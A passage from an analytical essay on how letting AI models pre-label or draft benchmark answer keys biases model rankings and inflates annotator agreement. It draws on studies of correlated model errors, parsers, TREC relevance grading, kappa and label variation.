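Whether C is a realistic model depends on how strongly errors correlate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models are wrong together. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

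p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each miss 20% of the items and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of items that both miss is 4% + 16% × ρ. Models C and A both miss 10% of the items, so the correlation between their errors is 0.375.

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge true and false claims from five datasets. Errors correlated at 0.36 on average between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. In the worked example, an 80% accurate model would score about 77% on the assisted labels at a correlation of 0.36, 76% at 0.26, and 73% if its errors were independent. Choosing competitors from other families thus removes only a small part of the advantage. If B's errors also correlated with A's at 0.26, B's score would rise to 78.5%, still well below A's 84%.

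Gorbett and colleagues calculated these correlations only for false claims that a model accepted as true, and they used a simple classifier to read the verdicts from the models' internal activations. The average correlation was 0.25 for the models' written answers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a higher average correlation between models' errors, 0.39, for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such pair would be expected. Kohli uses the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation, to estimate how many independent opinions a panel of k models contains. The result for these nine is only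 about 2.2. A benchmark builder who took label suggestions from a panel would therefore get much less protection against errors than the same number of independent models would give. However, Kohli counted a model as wrong whenever it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so not all of the shared errors are real mistakes.

When an item has more than two options, two models can both get it wrong and still choose different answers. An error in the answer key then helps only the models that chose the option wrongly marked as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer on two public leaderboards. Among 71 models answering four-option questions, pairs that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among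 the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard where most questions had ten options, pairs that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them, so a benchmark builder can't rely on names and companies to tell which competitors resemble the assisting model.

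Kim and colleagues also used individual models' answers as the answer key. Each key overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the one that produced it, especially those from the same company. It understated the accuracy of more accurate models, because a correct answer loses the point wherever the key is wrong.

A model's similarity to the model marking it affects its score, even when the two come from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of similarity much like Cohen's kappa. It subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies, and unlike a simple count of shared failures, it treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. In the paper's experiment, nine models marked the free-text answers of 39 others as right or wrong, without a reference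 answer. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although on a multiple-choice version of the questions with a known key, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Across all nine markers, models that resembled the marker got higher marks than equally accurate models that didn't.

A common precaution is to leave the models that helped with labeling out of the comparison. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), for instance, used Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini to derive labels, had people verify them, and excluded both models. This prevents the largest distortion, the advantage a model gets from labels it helped produce, but models that make similar judgments can still get a smaller advantage.

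*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), however, reports that the errors a model repeats every time it answers a question often differ from those of other models. This is compatible with the correlations above, because at a correlation of 0.26, two models that each miss 20% of the items share only about two fifths of their errors.

The models in these studies are mostly older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026. Goel and colleagues found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable, which suggests that the correlation between models' mistakes may now be higher. But more capable models also make fewer mistakes, so the share of items that two models both get wrong could still have fallen.

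### Experiments with parsers and search systems

The most direct test of the ranking problem predates current language models. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) studied parsers, programs that identify how the words in a sentence depend on one another. The researchers made three answer keys for 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For the first key, one person labelled each sentence from scratch and another reviewed the labels. For the second, people corrected the output of a parser called Turbo, and for the third, the output of a parser called RBG. The annotators were five students with two months of training and several months of practice, and they didn't know whether the labels they were correcting came from a person or a program.

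The table gives the percentage of words for which each parser found both the right connection and the right type of connection:

| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people from scratch | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Made by correcting Turbo's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| Made by correcting RBG's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The parsers are nearly tied on the human key, and each clearly wins on the key made from its own output. Each also gains two to three points on the key made from the other's output, because the parsers share some mistakes. C has the same advantage in the worked example. A parser appears to make about a third fewer errors on the key made from its own output than on the human key.

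The higher scores would be less worrying if the corrected labels were better. To check, a student who hadn't worked on the sentence ranked the competing labels without knowing their source. The student preferred the human label 74% to 85% of the time when the reviewer had approved a different answer that only one parser gave. This preference fell to between 52% and 58% when both parsers had given the approved answer. Much of the extra score a parser gets on its own key therefore seems to come from real mistakes in that key. The extra score that both parsers get may come partly from cases with two defensible answers.

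Schroeder and colleagues measured the same kind of effect in language models, a rise in F1 for GPT-4 and Llama. But rankings don't always change this much, and the best evidence for that comes from search.

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compares search systems. Professional assessors grade how relevant each retrieved passage is to a query. At TREC 2024, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues compared unaided grading with three procedures that used GPT-4o (*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, 2024). The assessors worked unaided on 27 queries. For another 30, GPT-4o first removed the passages it considered irrelevant, and the assessors then saw its grades for the rest and could change them.

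Nineteen teams had submitted 77 sets of results. To compare rankings of these sets, Upadhyay and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. On a measure of the quality of the first 20 results, the ranking from GPT-4o's grades had a tau of 0.89 with the ranking from unaided human grades and 0.87 with the ranking from assisted ones. Seeing GPT-4o's grades had therefore not moved the overall human ranking closer to GPT-4o's.

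On single queries, however, the average tau rose from 0.55 without assistance to 0.72 with it. The assessors' labels seem to have moved towards the model's, but these shifts apparently mattered little once Upadhyay and colleagues averaged over about 30 queries. The comparison isn't exact, because the assisted and unassisted queries were different. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) also reports that automatic and human grades ranked the systems similarly.

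Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, dispute the conclusion that automatic grades can replace human ones. Weak systems are easy to tell apart from strong ones, so including them raises the overall tau. Among the 20 best systems, tau between GPT-4o's ranking and the unaided human ranking was only 0.51, so the two rankings put roughly one pair of systems in four in opposite order. One system, deliberately built around GPT-4o's relevance judgements, ranked fifth under the automatic grades and 28th under the human ones.

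Clarke and Dietz then simulated every team doing something similar by re-sorting each system's results using the same grades that served as the answer key. Tau among the top 60 systems fell from about 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top five it was −0.40, meaning most pairs of those five were in the wrong order. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 on the automatic grades and between 0.68 and 0.72 on the human ones.

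Fully automatic labels are the extreme case of pre-labelling, in which annotators accept every suggestion, right or wrong. The simulation therefore doesn't predict what would happen with attentive assessors. Twenty-seven queries are also too few to rank close competitors reliably, and two human answer keys might differ on the top five as well. But the simulation shows why results from 2024 may not last. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) warned that evaluation becomes circular when the same model retrieves the passages and judges them. Few of the systems submitted in 2024 contained the grading model or a similar one, but in a benchmark of language models, any competitor could be related to the assisting model.

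Agreement with a model can also rise because assistance corrects human mistakes. In another part of the 2024 conference, assessors judged whether a cited passage supported a sentence. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, found that the assessors' labels matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time without assistance and 72% with it. Another person then relabelled 537 cases in which an assessor and GPT-4o disagreed. For the unaided labels, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%. Some assessors had evidently missed supporting statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. Part of the rise from 56% to 72% may therefore come from correcting such mistakes, though one person's judgments aren't enough to establish how much.

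### Criterion contamination and incorporation bias

This problem arose in other fields long before machine learning. An employer can check whether a hiring test works by comparing applicants' test scores with their supervisors' later ratings. If the supervisors have seen the scores, they may rate people accordingly, which would make the test seem to predict performance better than it does. Personnel psychologists call this criterion contamination, and the usual remedy is to keep the scores from the supervisors.

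Medical researchers evaluate a new diagnostic test against a reference standard, the best available way of deciding whether a patient has the disease. Two forms of bias can affect this comparison. Review bias arises when the person who interprets the reference standard knows the new test's result. Incorporation bias arises when that result is part of the reference standard. An annotator who checks a model's label against the document risks review bias. Keeping the model's label unless someone objects is closer to incorporation bias, because the model's answer is then part of the benchmark's standard.

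In 1999, Jeroen Lijmer and colleagues estimated the size of such effects by comparing published studies of diagnostic tests. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. This ratio was 1.3 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.9) when the person interpreting the reference standard knew the test result. For a test that is right for 80% of sick people and 80% of healthy people, a factor of 1.3 would raise both figures to about 82%.

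That is a small effect, and the interval is consistent with no effect. The studies also differed in other ways that may explain some of it. But the medical estimate could easily be too low for benchmarks that ask annotators to judge, for example, whether an argument is persuasive, because they have much less evidence to rely on than a pathologist who knows a scan result but can still examine a tissue sample.

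QUADAS-2, a 2011 checklist for judging the quality of diagnostic studies, includes the question of whether the reference standard was interpreted without knowledge of the result of the test under evaluation. The equivalent question for a benchmark is whether annotators settled on their labels before seeing answers from any model the benchmark will rank.

### Human errors can favour some models too

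The worked example assumes that unaided annotators' errors are independent of the models' errors. This makes unaided labels look better than they are, because people and models make some of the same mistakes. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, compared models with students on 3,202 four-option questions. When a model was wrong, the chance that it had chosen the students' most common wrong answer was usually between 49% and 59%, compared with a third for a random pick among the wrong answers. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that people and models fail on some of the same everyday reasoning problems, and that small changes of wording affect both. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), the mix of error types was similar for models and people.

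Suppose the unaided annotators are still wrong on 15% of all items, but wrong on 30% of the items A misses and 30% of the items B misses. A's score rises from 71% to 77% and B's from 74% to 79%. The gap narrows, but the ranking is still correct. If only A's errors overlapped with the annotators' in this way, A would score 77% and B 74%, and the unaided labels would produce the wrong ranking too.

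The objection applies when some models share people's errors much more than others do. Liu and colleagues found that models from half a billion to 72 billion parameters overlapped with people's errors to a broadly similar degree, which suggests that the overlap raises most models' scores by similar amounts. However, their models came from only two families, and the human errors came from students taking a test, who make different mistakes from trained annotators with a document in front of them.

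A model can learn an answer key's errors during training. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) summarises work from 2021 by Curtis Northcutt and others, who estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. Correcting these labels didn't change the ranking of models on the full versions of two image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The ranking changed only when the researchers increased the share of previously mislabelled images. When that share rose by 6 percentage points, for example, the small model ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50. Larger models did worse on the corrected images because they had learned more of the systematic labelling errors in their training data.

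Newer results suggest that the best models can get a fair number of their points from such errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) compared 103 models on difficult images. Correcting the ImageNet labels raised the best model's score only from 64.3% to 65.3%, but 13% of the answers originally marked right had matched wrong labels, and 26% of those originally marked wrong were now marked right. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels in a test of whether models report objects that aren't in a picture, and some of the models with the best original scores dropped to the bottom of the ranking.

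Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for suspicious agreement of this kind among 114 models on seven benchmarks. Their method flags items on which stronger models are more likely than weaker ones to contradict the answer key. Most reward models, which learn to score answers by how much people would like them, matched about 38% of the labels that appeared to be wrong. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2, matched 78%. Land and Bikel consider it plausible that the model had trained on overlapping data or that its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark. The method can't find errors that all strong models share with the key, which are the type that pre-labelling with a strong model is most likely to leave behind.

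Unaided labels do not guarantee a fair ranking, but they have an advantage over assisted ones. Pre-labelling puts one model's errors into the answer key, and that model or its relatives will often be among those being ranked. Human errors favour a model only if it resembles people more closely than the other models do, or has learned from similarly flawed labels.

*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) also argues that an answer key ranks systems too low if they are better than the person or model that made it. On yes-or-no items, a perfect model scores only 85% against labels that are 85% accurate, but another model can overtake it only by sharing enough of the labels' errors. If people's mistakes are scattered, a model that is more accurate than they are will score too low but can still rank first.

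### When assisted labels still rank models correctly

Assisted labels can be good enough for many comparisons. If two models share the same number of errors with the answer key, the more accurate one scores higher. This is why B scores higher than D on the assisted labels in the worked example, although both score far too low. Two successive versions of a model may be similar enough to the assisting model to be compared fairly with each other, even when neither can be compared fairly with a competitor's model.

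More careful checking also helps. With the other rates unchanged, B overtakes A if annotators keep fewer than about 16% of A's wrong suggestions, instead of the 40% assumed in the example. This threshold is lower when the models are closer in accuracy. If B were right only 81% of the time, annotators would have to keep fewer than about 8% of A's wrong suggestions.

The formula also limits how much wrong labels can change a ranking. Two models' shared errors with the key can differ by at most the share of wrong labels, so wrong labels can reverse the order of two models only if their true accuracies differ by less than twice that share. A key with 1% wrong labels can't reverse models that are more than 2 points apart, no matter whose errors it contains. With 12% wrong labels, as in the example, the limit is 24 points, so it rules out few reversals.

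One argument for assistance is that it may reduce labeling errors. If a strong model's help reduced wrong labels from 5% to 1%, the largest possible distortion of the gap between two models' scores would shrink from 10 points to 2. That would be enough to tell a strong model from a mediocre one, but it may not be enough to rank leading models, which are often only a point or two apart. The benchmark's builders also have to know that 99% of the labels are correct, and the most direct way to check is to have people label a sample without seeing the model's suggestions. They could also use that sample to correct the scores statistically.

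## Why assisted annotators agree more, and what is lost

Benchmark builders who lack an unaided sample usually offer inter-annotator agreement as evidence that their labels are good. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, James (2026) gives the usual interpretation that high agreement suggests clear guidelines and labels that other people could reproduce, while low agreement can point to vague instructions, too little training or a subjective task. This interpretation assumes that annotators chose their labels independently. Pre-labelling violates that assumption because everyone who labels an item sees the same proposed label first.

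### How copying raises kappa

The chance rate in Cohen's kappa, p_e, depends on how often each annotator uses each label. If both say yes to half the items, they would both say yes by chance on 25% and both say no on another 25%, so p_e is 50%. If both say no to 90% of the items, p_e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and agreement on 90% of the items then gives a kappa of only 0.44.

Suppose two annotators label yes-or-no items, half of which are yes. They agree with each other on 70% of the items, which gives a kappa of 0.40, and each also agrees with a model's suggestions 70% of the time. Now suppose each copies the suggestion on a random half of the items, independently of the other. Both copy on a quarter of the items, so they always agree on those. On the other three quarters, at least one uses their own judgement, and they still agree 70% of the time. Total agreement is 25% + 0.75 × 70%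 = 77.5%, and kappa rises to 0.55. On a scale many researchers use, this moves the labels from "fair" to "moderate" agreement.

If the two annotators and the model are each right on 82% of the items, and their errors are independent, any two of them agree 70% of the time. Copying some of the model's labels raises the annotators' agreement to 77.5%, but each annotator is still right on 82%. A reader who assumed that the annotators had worked separately would infer from the 77.5% agreement that each was right on about 87%.

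Kappa can even rise while the labels get much worse. The last two rows of this table assume that the "suggestion" is a coin flip, shown to both annotators:

| What the annotators do | Agreement | Kappa | Each annotator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work unaided | 70% | 0.40 | 82% |
| Copy a model as accurate as they are on half of the items | 77.5% | 0.55 | 82% |
| Copy a coin flip on half of the items | 67.5% | 0.35 | 66% |
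| Copy a coin flip on 80% of the items | 83% | 0.66 | 56% |

Real annotators don't copy at random. They probably copy more when they are unsure, which improves their labels if the suggestions are good. But kappa would rise whether or not the labels improved, so readers can't use the rise to judge label quality. Kappa's correction for chance doesn't help because it uses only the overall share of each label. Copying a balanced set of suggestions leaves those shares at 50%, so p_e doesn't change.

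Copying also makes the assisting model look like a more reliable annotator than the people it assists. In the second row of the table, the model and the two annotators are all equally accurate. Yet each annotator agrees with the model on 85% of the items, a kappa of 0.70, while the two annotators have a kappa of only 0.55 with each other.

Researchers judge models by comparing model-human agreement with agreement between humans. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of the annotation process from 1,603 language-technology papers, after first testing it on 41 papers that people had labelled. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, was 0.606 between Gemini and the final human labels and 0.585 between the human annotators. This comparison is informative because at least two people had labelled each paper independently. If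 they had started from Gemini's answers, both figures would probably have been higher, and a favourable comparison would have been little evidence that Gemini labels as well as people do.

The same audit found that papers often omit agreement values and how annotators settled disagreements, especially when people were evaluating models. A paper that reports a kappa for assisted labels should also report one for unaided labels on comparable items, because otherwise readers can't tell how much of the agreement came from the suggestions.

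### When disagreement is part of the answer

The discussion so far has assumed that each item has one right answer. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that researchers make this assumption too readily. Annotation projects usually try to minimise disagreement because they treat it as noise, but people can also disagree because a judgement is subjective or several answers are plausible. Plank calls this human label variation and argues that it matters for evaluating models as well as training them.

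If four people in ten don't find a joke offensive, they haven't necessarily misread it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators' demographic backgrounds influenced what they found offensive, and their social and political attitudes affected what they labelled as sexist. Disagreement about the sentiment of a sarcastic review, or about whether a scuffle in a blurry video counts as a fight, isn't necessarily a mistake either.

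One solution is to publish every annotator's label. A benchmark can then score a model by how closely its probabilities match the split among annotators, rather than by whether it picks the majority's label. *Proceedings of the 4th Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP* (Abercrombie, Basile and colleagues, 2025) includes a dataset of offensive English with every annotator's label. "Perspectivist" here means treating annotators' differing views as data. The NLPerspectives *Call for Papers* for that workshop announced a shared task, Learning with Disagreement, on how to model and evaluate such benchmarks.

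A benchmark that scores models against the full split of annotators' labels is more sensitive to suggestions than one that uses majority labels. Suppose six of ten unaided annotators call a comment offensive. A model that gives a 60% probability of "offensive" matches them exactly. If the annotators first see the suggestion "offensive" and two of the four dissenters accept it, the split becomes eight to two. The majority label stays the same, so a benchmark that uses majority labels is unaffected. But on the benchmark that uses the split, the first model is now 20 points off, and an overconfident model that gives 80% gets a perfect score. If the suggestion had been "not offensive" and three of the original six had accepted it, the split would be three to seven and the majority label would have changed too.

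### Housing comments and ambiguous videos

Schroeder and colleagues found a sign of this convergence. All five annotators chose 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided and up to 38% when they saw them, but different people worked in each condition. In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) had the same annotators work first without a model and then by correcting a language model's labels. They labelled English social media comments about the housing market for how concerned the writer was, which factors affected affordability, and what the writer thought made things better or worse.

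Agreement was much higher in the second round. The annotators also used the labels in significantly different proportions and combined them differently. The model's own labels did not change in a similar way, as they should have if the second round had contained different kinds of comments. Francis and colleagues conclude that pre-labelling made the annotations converge and reduced the annotators' subjectivity.

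That is the most plausible reading, but practice could also explain the result. Everyone had more practice by the second round, which can raise agreement and change how people use a set of labels. The model's labels control for the comments but not for the annotators' experience. Having half of the annotators start with suggestions would have separated the effect of suggestions from the effect of practice.

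Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, did balance the order of assisted and unassisted labelling. Eighteen university volunteers each labelled ten clips of surveillance-style footage, five with suggestions and five without, giving 180 sessions on 30 clips. They marked where each event began and ended, what it was, and whether it was normal or abnormal. The suggestions came from a system built on CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Annotators could change, split, merge or delete them.

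With suggestions, the average session took 146 seconds instead of 190, a saving of 23%. Agreement between pairs of annotators rose from 0.62 to 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical labelling. Gutiérrez and colleagues then broke the disagreement into parts:

| Kind of variation | Unaided | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of start times | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Spread of end times | 2.10 | 1.21 |
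| Variance in the number of events marked | 0.72 | 1.26 |
| Entropy of event labels | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| Entropy of normal/abnormal labels | 0.64 | 0.60 |

With the model's suggestions, annotators agreed more closely on where events began and ended but differed more in how many they marked, apparently because some split the model's segments where others merged them. Entropy, which measures how evenly the labels are spread and is zero if one label covers everything, barely changed. Annotators were not merely rubber-stamping the suggestions, since the edit logs show that they left only 24% of the suggested segments untouched and relabelled half. Gutiérrez and colleagues cautiously conclude that the suggestions mostly helped people place boundaries and caused no large collapse in meaning.

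The entropy figures are weaker evidence for this than they look. For each clip, the calculation pools all the annotators' labels over its whole length. If a clip shows a quiet shop in the first half and a robbery in the second, and all the annotators label it that way, the pooled labels are half normal and half abnormal. The result is the same if half the annotators call the entire clip normal and the other half call it all abnormal. The entropy is therefore the same whether the annotators agree completely or split evenly. The stable figures show that people kept using a similar range of labels, but not that they kept disagreeing about the same moments.

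Tidier boundaries may not explain much of the rise in pairwise agreement. Gutiérrez and colleagues calculated agreement after dividing each clip into 25-second bins, and annotators moved the suggested boundaries by only a second or so on average. Differences that small would rarely change a bin's label. Some of the rise could come from annotators converging on what the events were.

Comparing annotations with a human consensus can't settle this either. Individual annotations matched the consensus about equally well with suggestions (0.64) and without (0.63). But the consensus for each clip combined all six annotations, including those by people who had seen the suggestions. It also included the annotation being compared, which Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge makes the comparison circular. With an average of three annotators per clip in each condition, the experiment could easily have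 missed the loss of a minority view.

Suggestions can also add variety. FrameNet is a database of the typical situations, or frames, that words evoke, such as buying or travelling. Belcavello, Matos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*, found that assisted annotation produced more diverse frames than unaided annotation, with similar coverage. A suggestion can evidently bring up a frame that an annotator wouldn't have thought of. However, this variety is across the whole dataset, and two annotators who accept the same unusual suggestion still disagree less with each other.

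### What the annotators converge on

The amount of variation that pre-labelling removes also depends on how varied the suggestions are. Chehbouni and colleagues warn that language models used as annotators tend to agree more than people do, and that relying on them for contested questions such as hate speech risks losing informative disagreement.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) compared agreement among people with agreement among language models. Thirty-three graduate students judged chatbot replies in 720 conversations, two students per conversation. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.48 when the students rated single replies and 0.43 when they compared two. It was above 0.8 for most pairs of language models and 0.75 for the remaining pair. Replies that caused strong disagreement among the models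 almost never did so among the students, so benchmark builders can't find the items people disagree on by checking where models differ.

These models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and three of the five pairs consisted of two versions of the same model. Dsouza and Kovatchev also inferred the labels from how predictable each reply was to each model, rather than asking the models for them. High agreement is therefore less surprising than it would be between unrelated models answering a question. By contrast, *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) compared seven models with human coders on six features of synchronised behaviour and found that the models agreed with one another less than people did on all six.

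A model can also give consistent answers that differ from people's. In *Argument Quality Annotation and Gender Bias Detection in Financial Communication* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemma 2 rated arguments nearly the same way across repeated runs with little randomness, but their ratings resembled people's less than Llama 3.1's did. Annotators who see the same model's suggestions take on its consistency, whether or not that consistency reflects anything about the arguments.

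The more specific danger is label collapse, in which models put most items into a few safe categories. Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSoc-4D*, had four commercial models label Bengali social media comments by topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm. The instructions told them to choose "Other", "Neutral" or "No" when unsure. People labelled 500 of the comments under the same instructions. The counts were:

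| Label | People | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 46 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 26 |
| Sarcastic | 35 | 12 | 2 | 7 | 33 |
| Neutral sentiment | 316 | 446 | 460 | 470 | 173 |
| "Other" topic | 291 | 427 | 390 | 441 | 169 |

The instructions, which Pramanik and colleagues blame for the collapse, surely contributed, but they can't be the whole cause, because people following the same rules marked five times as many comments hateful as ChatGPT did. Claude largely avoided the safe categories and erred in the other direction, labeling 231 comments negative, compared with 90 for people.

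On sarcasm, the four models appeared to agree almost perfectly because nearly all their answers were "No", but Fleiss' kappa was about zero. Two models that answer "No" at random to 96.4% of comments, the average rate, would agree 93% of the time. A correction for chance such as kappa can detect this kind of agreement because it shows up in the overall share of each label, but it can't detect two people copying the same answer on the same item.

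Pre-labelling could combine the two problems. If annotators corrected ChatGPT's labels on these 500 comments but left half of the hateful comments it missed labelled "No", the number labelled hateful would fall from 46 to about 28. Many of the lost comments would appear to have firm agreement, because all the annotators would have seen the same "No". A benchmark for detecting hate speech would mostly lose the comments that are hard for ChatGPT, which are the most important ones to include.

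### Fewer mistakes or fewer views

Defenders of assistance can fairly reply that a lot of disagreement is error. If two people disagree about whether a contract contains a termination clause, at least one of them has probably overlooked something, and a suggestion that points to the clause makes them agree by correcting the mistake. Thakur and colleagues found that some search assessors had missed supporting statements that GPT-4o identified.

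Even on subjective tasks, disagreement can reflect inexperience. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, had 24 linguistics students classify the evaluative language in TED talks, for example as expressing a feeling or judging a person's behaviour. The students had practised for much of a semester, but their agreement was still not high. The models tested scored best against an experienced linguist's labels, reaching an F1 of 0.77 after further training. None of the students were native English speakers, and although the class discussed difficult examples, the annotators did not repeatedly discuss their labels with each other, so probably not all their disagreements were valuable perspectives. However, one linguist's answers are a weak standard for a task that the researchers call highly subjective.

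For items with one right answer, a builder can tell copying from correction by comparing assisted annotators with unaided ones. In the copying example, unaided annotators agree with each other 70% of the time. Assisted annotators who copy half of the suggestions agree with each other 77.5% of the time, but still agree with unaided annotators 70% of the time. If the suggestions had made people 95% accurate, their agreement with unaided annotators would rise to about 78%. So if agreement rises only among people who saw the same suggestions, they are probably copying. Gutiérrez and colleagues' data would allow this comparison, since people labelled every clip under both conditions.

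Comparing assisted annotators with unaided ones can mislead if the model makes the same mistakes as people, because copying those mistakes also raises agreement between the two groups. The comparison fails altogether on contested items. When unaided people split 60 to 40, two of them chosen at random agree 52% of the time, but an annotator who always accepts a suggestion that matches the majority agrees with them 60% of the time. The increase would look like corrected errors, even though the assisted annotator had only stopped giving the minority's answer.

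If a second group of unaided annotators splits on a contested item in much the same way as the first, and the dissenters keep their answers when they return to it later, the disagreement is probably real and the benchmark should preserve it. If the split disappears or different people dissent each time, it more likely comes from slips or from the way the question was asked. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students judged the same replies twice, once by rating them singly and once by comparing them. The items that caused strong disagreement in one format overlapped little with those that caused it in the other (0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1). Some change was to be expected because the two formats ask slightly different questions, but an overlap that low suggests that much of the disagreement in an unaided dataset may have little to do with the items themselves.

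## Reference answers and rubrics drafted by models

The gold label for an open-ended question is a text, either a reference answer or a rubric. Annotators who are given a model's draft of this text usually edit it rather than accept or reject it whole, and whatever they leave unchanged becomes part of the answer key.

Suppose a benchmark asks for a walking tour of a city for elderly visitors. A model drafts a rubric that requires five stops, opening hours, a total distance and a timetable. The annotator finds each criterion reasonable and tightens the wording of one. The draft omits rest breaks and step-free routes, and nothing prompts the annotator to add them. The finished rubric contains no false statement, but a tour that many elderly visitors couldn't complete can still get full marks. Choi and colleagues' policy experts likewise ended up with far fewer topics when they started from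 GPT-4's list.

The drafting model, and models like it, can gain from such an answer key in three ways:

- Shared wording. Their answers repeat phrases and layout that survived from the draft, which helps whenever the grader compares an answer with a reference text.
- Shared views on what matters. Their answers tend to cover the points that the drafting model thought of and to omit the ones it overlooked.
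- Self-preference. An LLM judge may be too generous to its own answers or to those of related models, even if people wrote the whole answer key.

Each effect needs its own remedy. An expert who rewrites a model's reference answer removes the shared wording but keeps the model's choice of content. An expert who writes the rubric from scratch also removes the model's influence on content, but the judge model can still score its own answers too highly. Using a different judge doesn't correct a rubric that leaves out rest breaks.

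The choice of content can reverse a ranking even if every criterion is sound. Suppose an expert working alone would list ten points. A model's draft also has ten, seven of which are on the expert's list. The expert, now editing the draft, deletes one of the other three and adds one point that the model missed. Model A wrote the draft, and model B is unrelated to it:

| Kind of point | Expert's own rubric | Edited draft | Share A covers | Share B covers |
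|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and model both think of it | 7 | 7 | 80% | 80% |
| Only the model thinks of it | 0 | 2 | 90% | 50% |
| Only the expert thinks of it | 3 | 1 | 30% | 60% |

A scores 65% and B 74% on the expert's own rubric, but A scores 77% and B 72% on the edited draft. A reviewer who checked the edited draft line by line would find nothing to correct.

### Edited translations as references

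Machine translation researchers dealt with wording shared between references and system output long before anyone graded chatbots. They score a translation system automatically by comparing its output with a reference translation. BLEU, for many years the standard measure, counts how many short word sequences in the output also appear in the reference. A cheap way to produce references is post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine's output.

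Suppose one system produces "The meeting was postponed because of the weather", and the translator sees nothing to fix. That sentence becomes the reference, so the system gets a perfect score. Another system's "They put off the meeting owing to bad weather" is just as good but scores badly because it shares no sequence longer than two words with the reference.

In 2006, Matthew Snover and colleagues used this property to score systems. An editor changes a system's output only as much as necessary to make it fluent and correct, and the amount of editing is the system's error score. The method is fair because every system gets its own edited reference. If a benchmark instead scores all systems against one system's edited output, only that system benefits, as with the parsers that Berzak and colleagues tested.

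Antonio Toral reported in 2019 that post-edited translations were simpler, more uniform and more influenced by the source language than translations people made from scratch. Any system whose output shares these traits, not only the one that produced the draft, may therefore match a post-edited reference better than one written from scratch.

A language model can now generate a whole translation test. In 2025, Wenda Xu and colleagues found that such tests favoured the model that had created them when the task was to translate into English from languages with little training data. Both the generated test texts and the use of the model as evaluator contributed to the bias, which was larger when the two were combined. Replacing only the evaluator would therefore not have removed all of it.

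LLM judges don't count matching word sequences as BLEU does, so they should penalize an answer less for being worded differently from the reference. It is hard to tell how much wording still affects their scores, because a reference that shares an answer's wording usually shares its content too.

### What models leave out of a rubric

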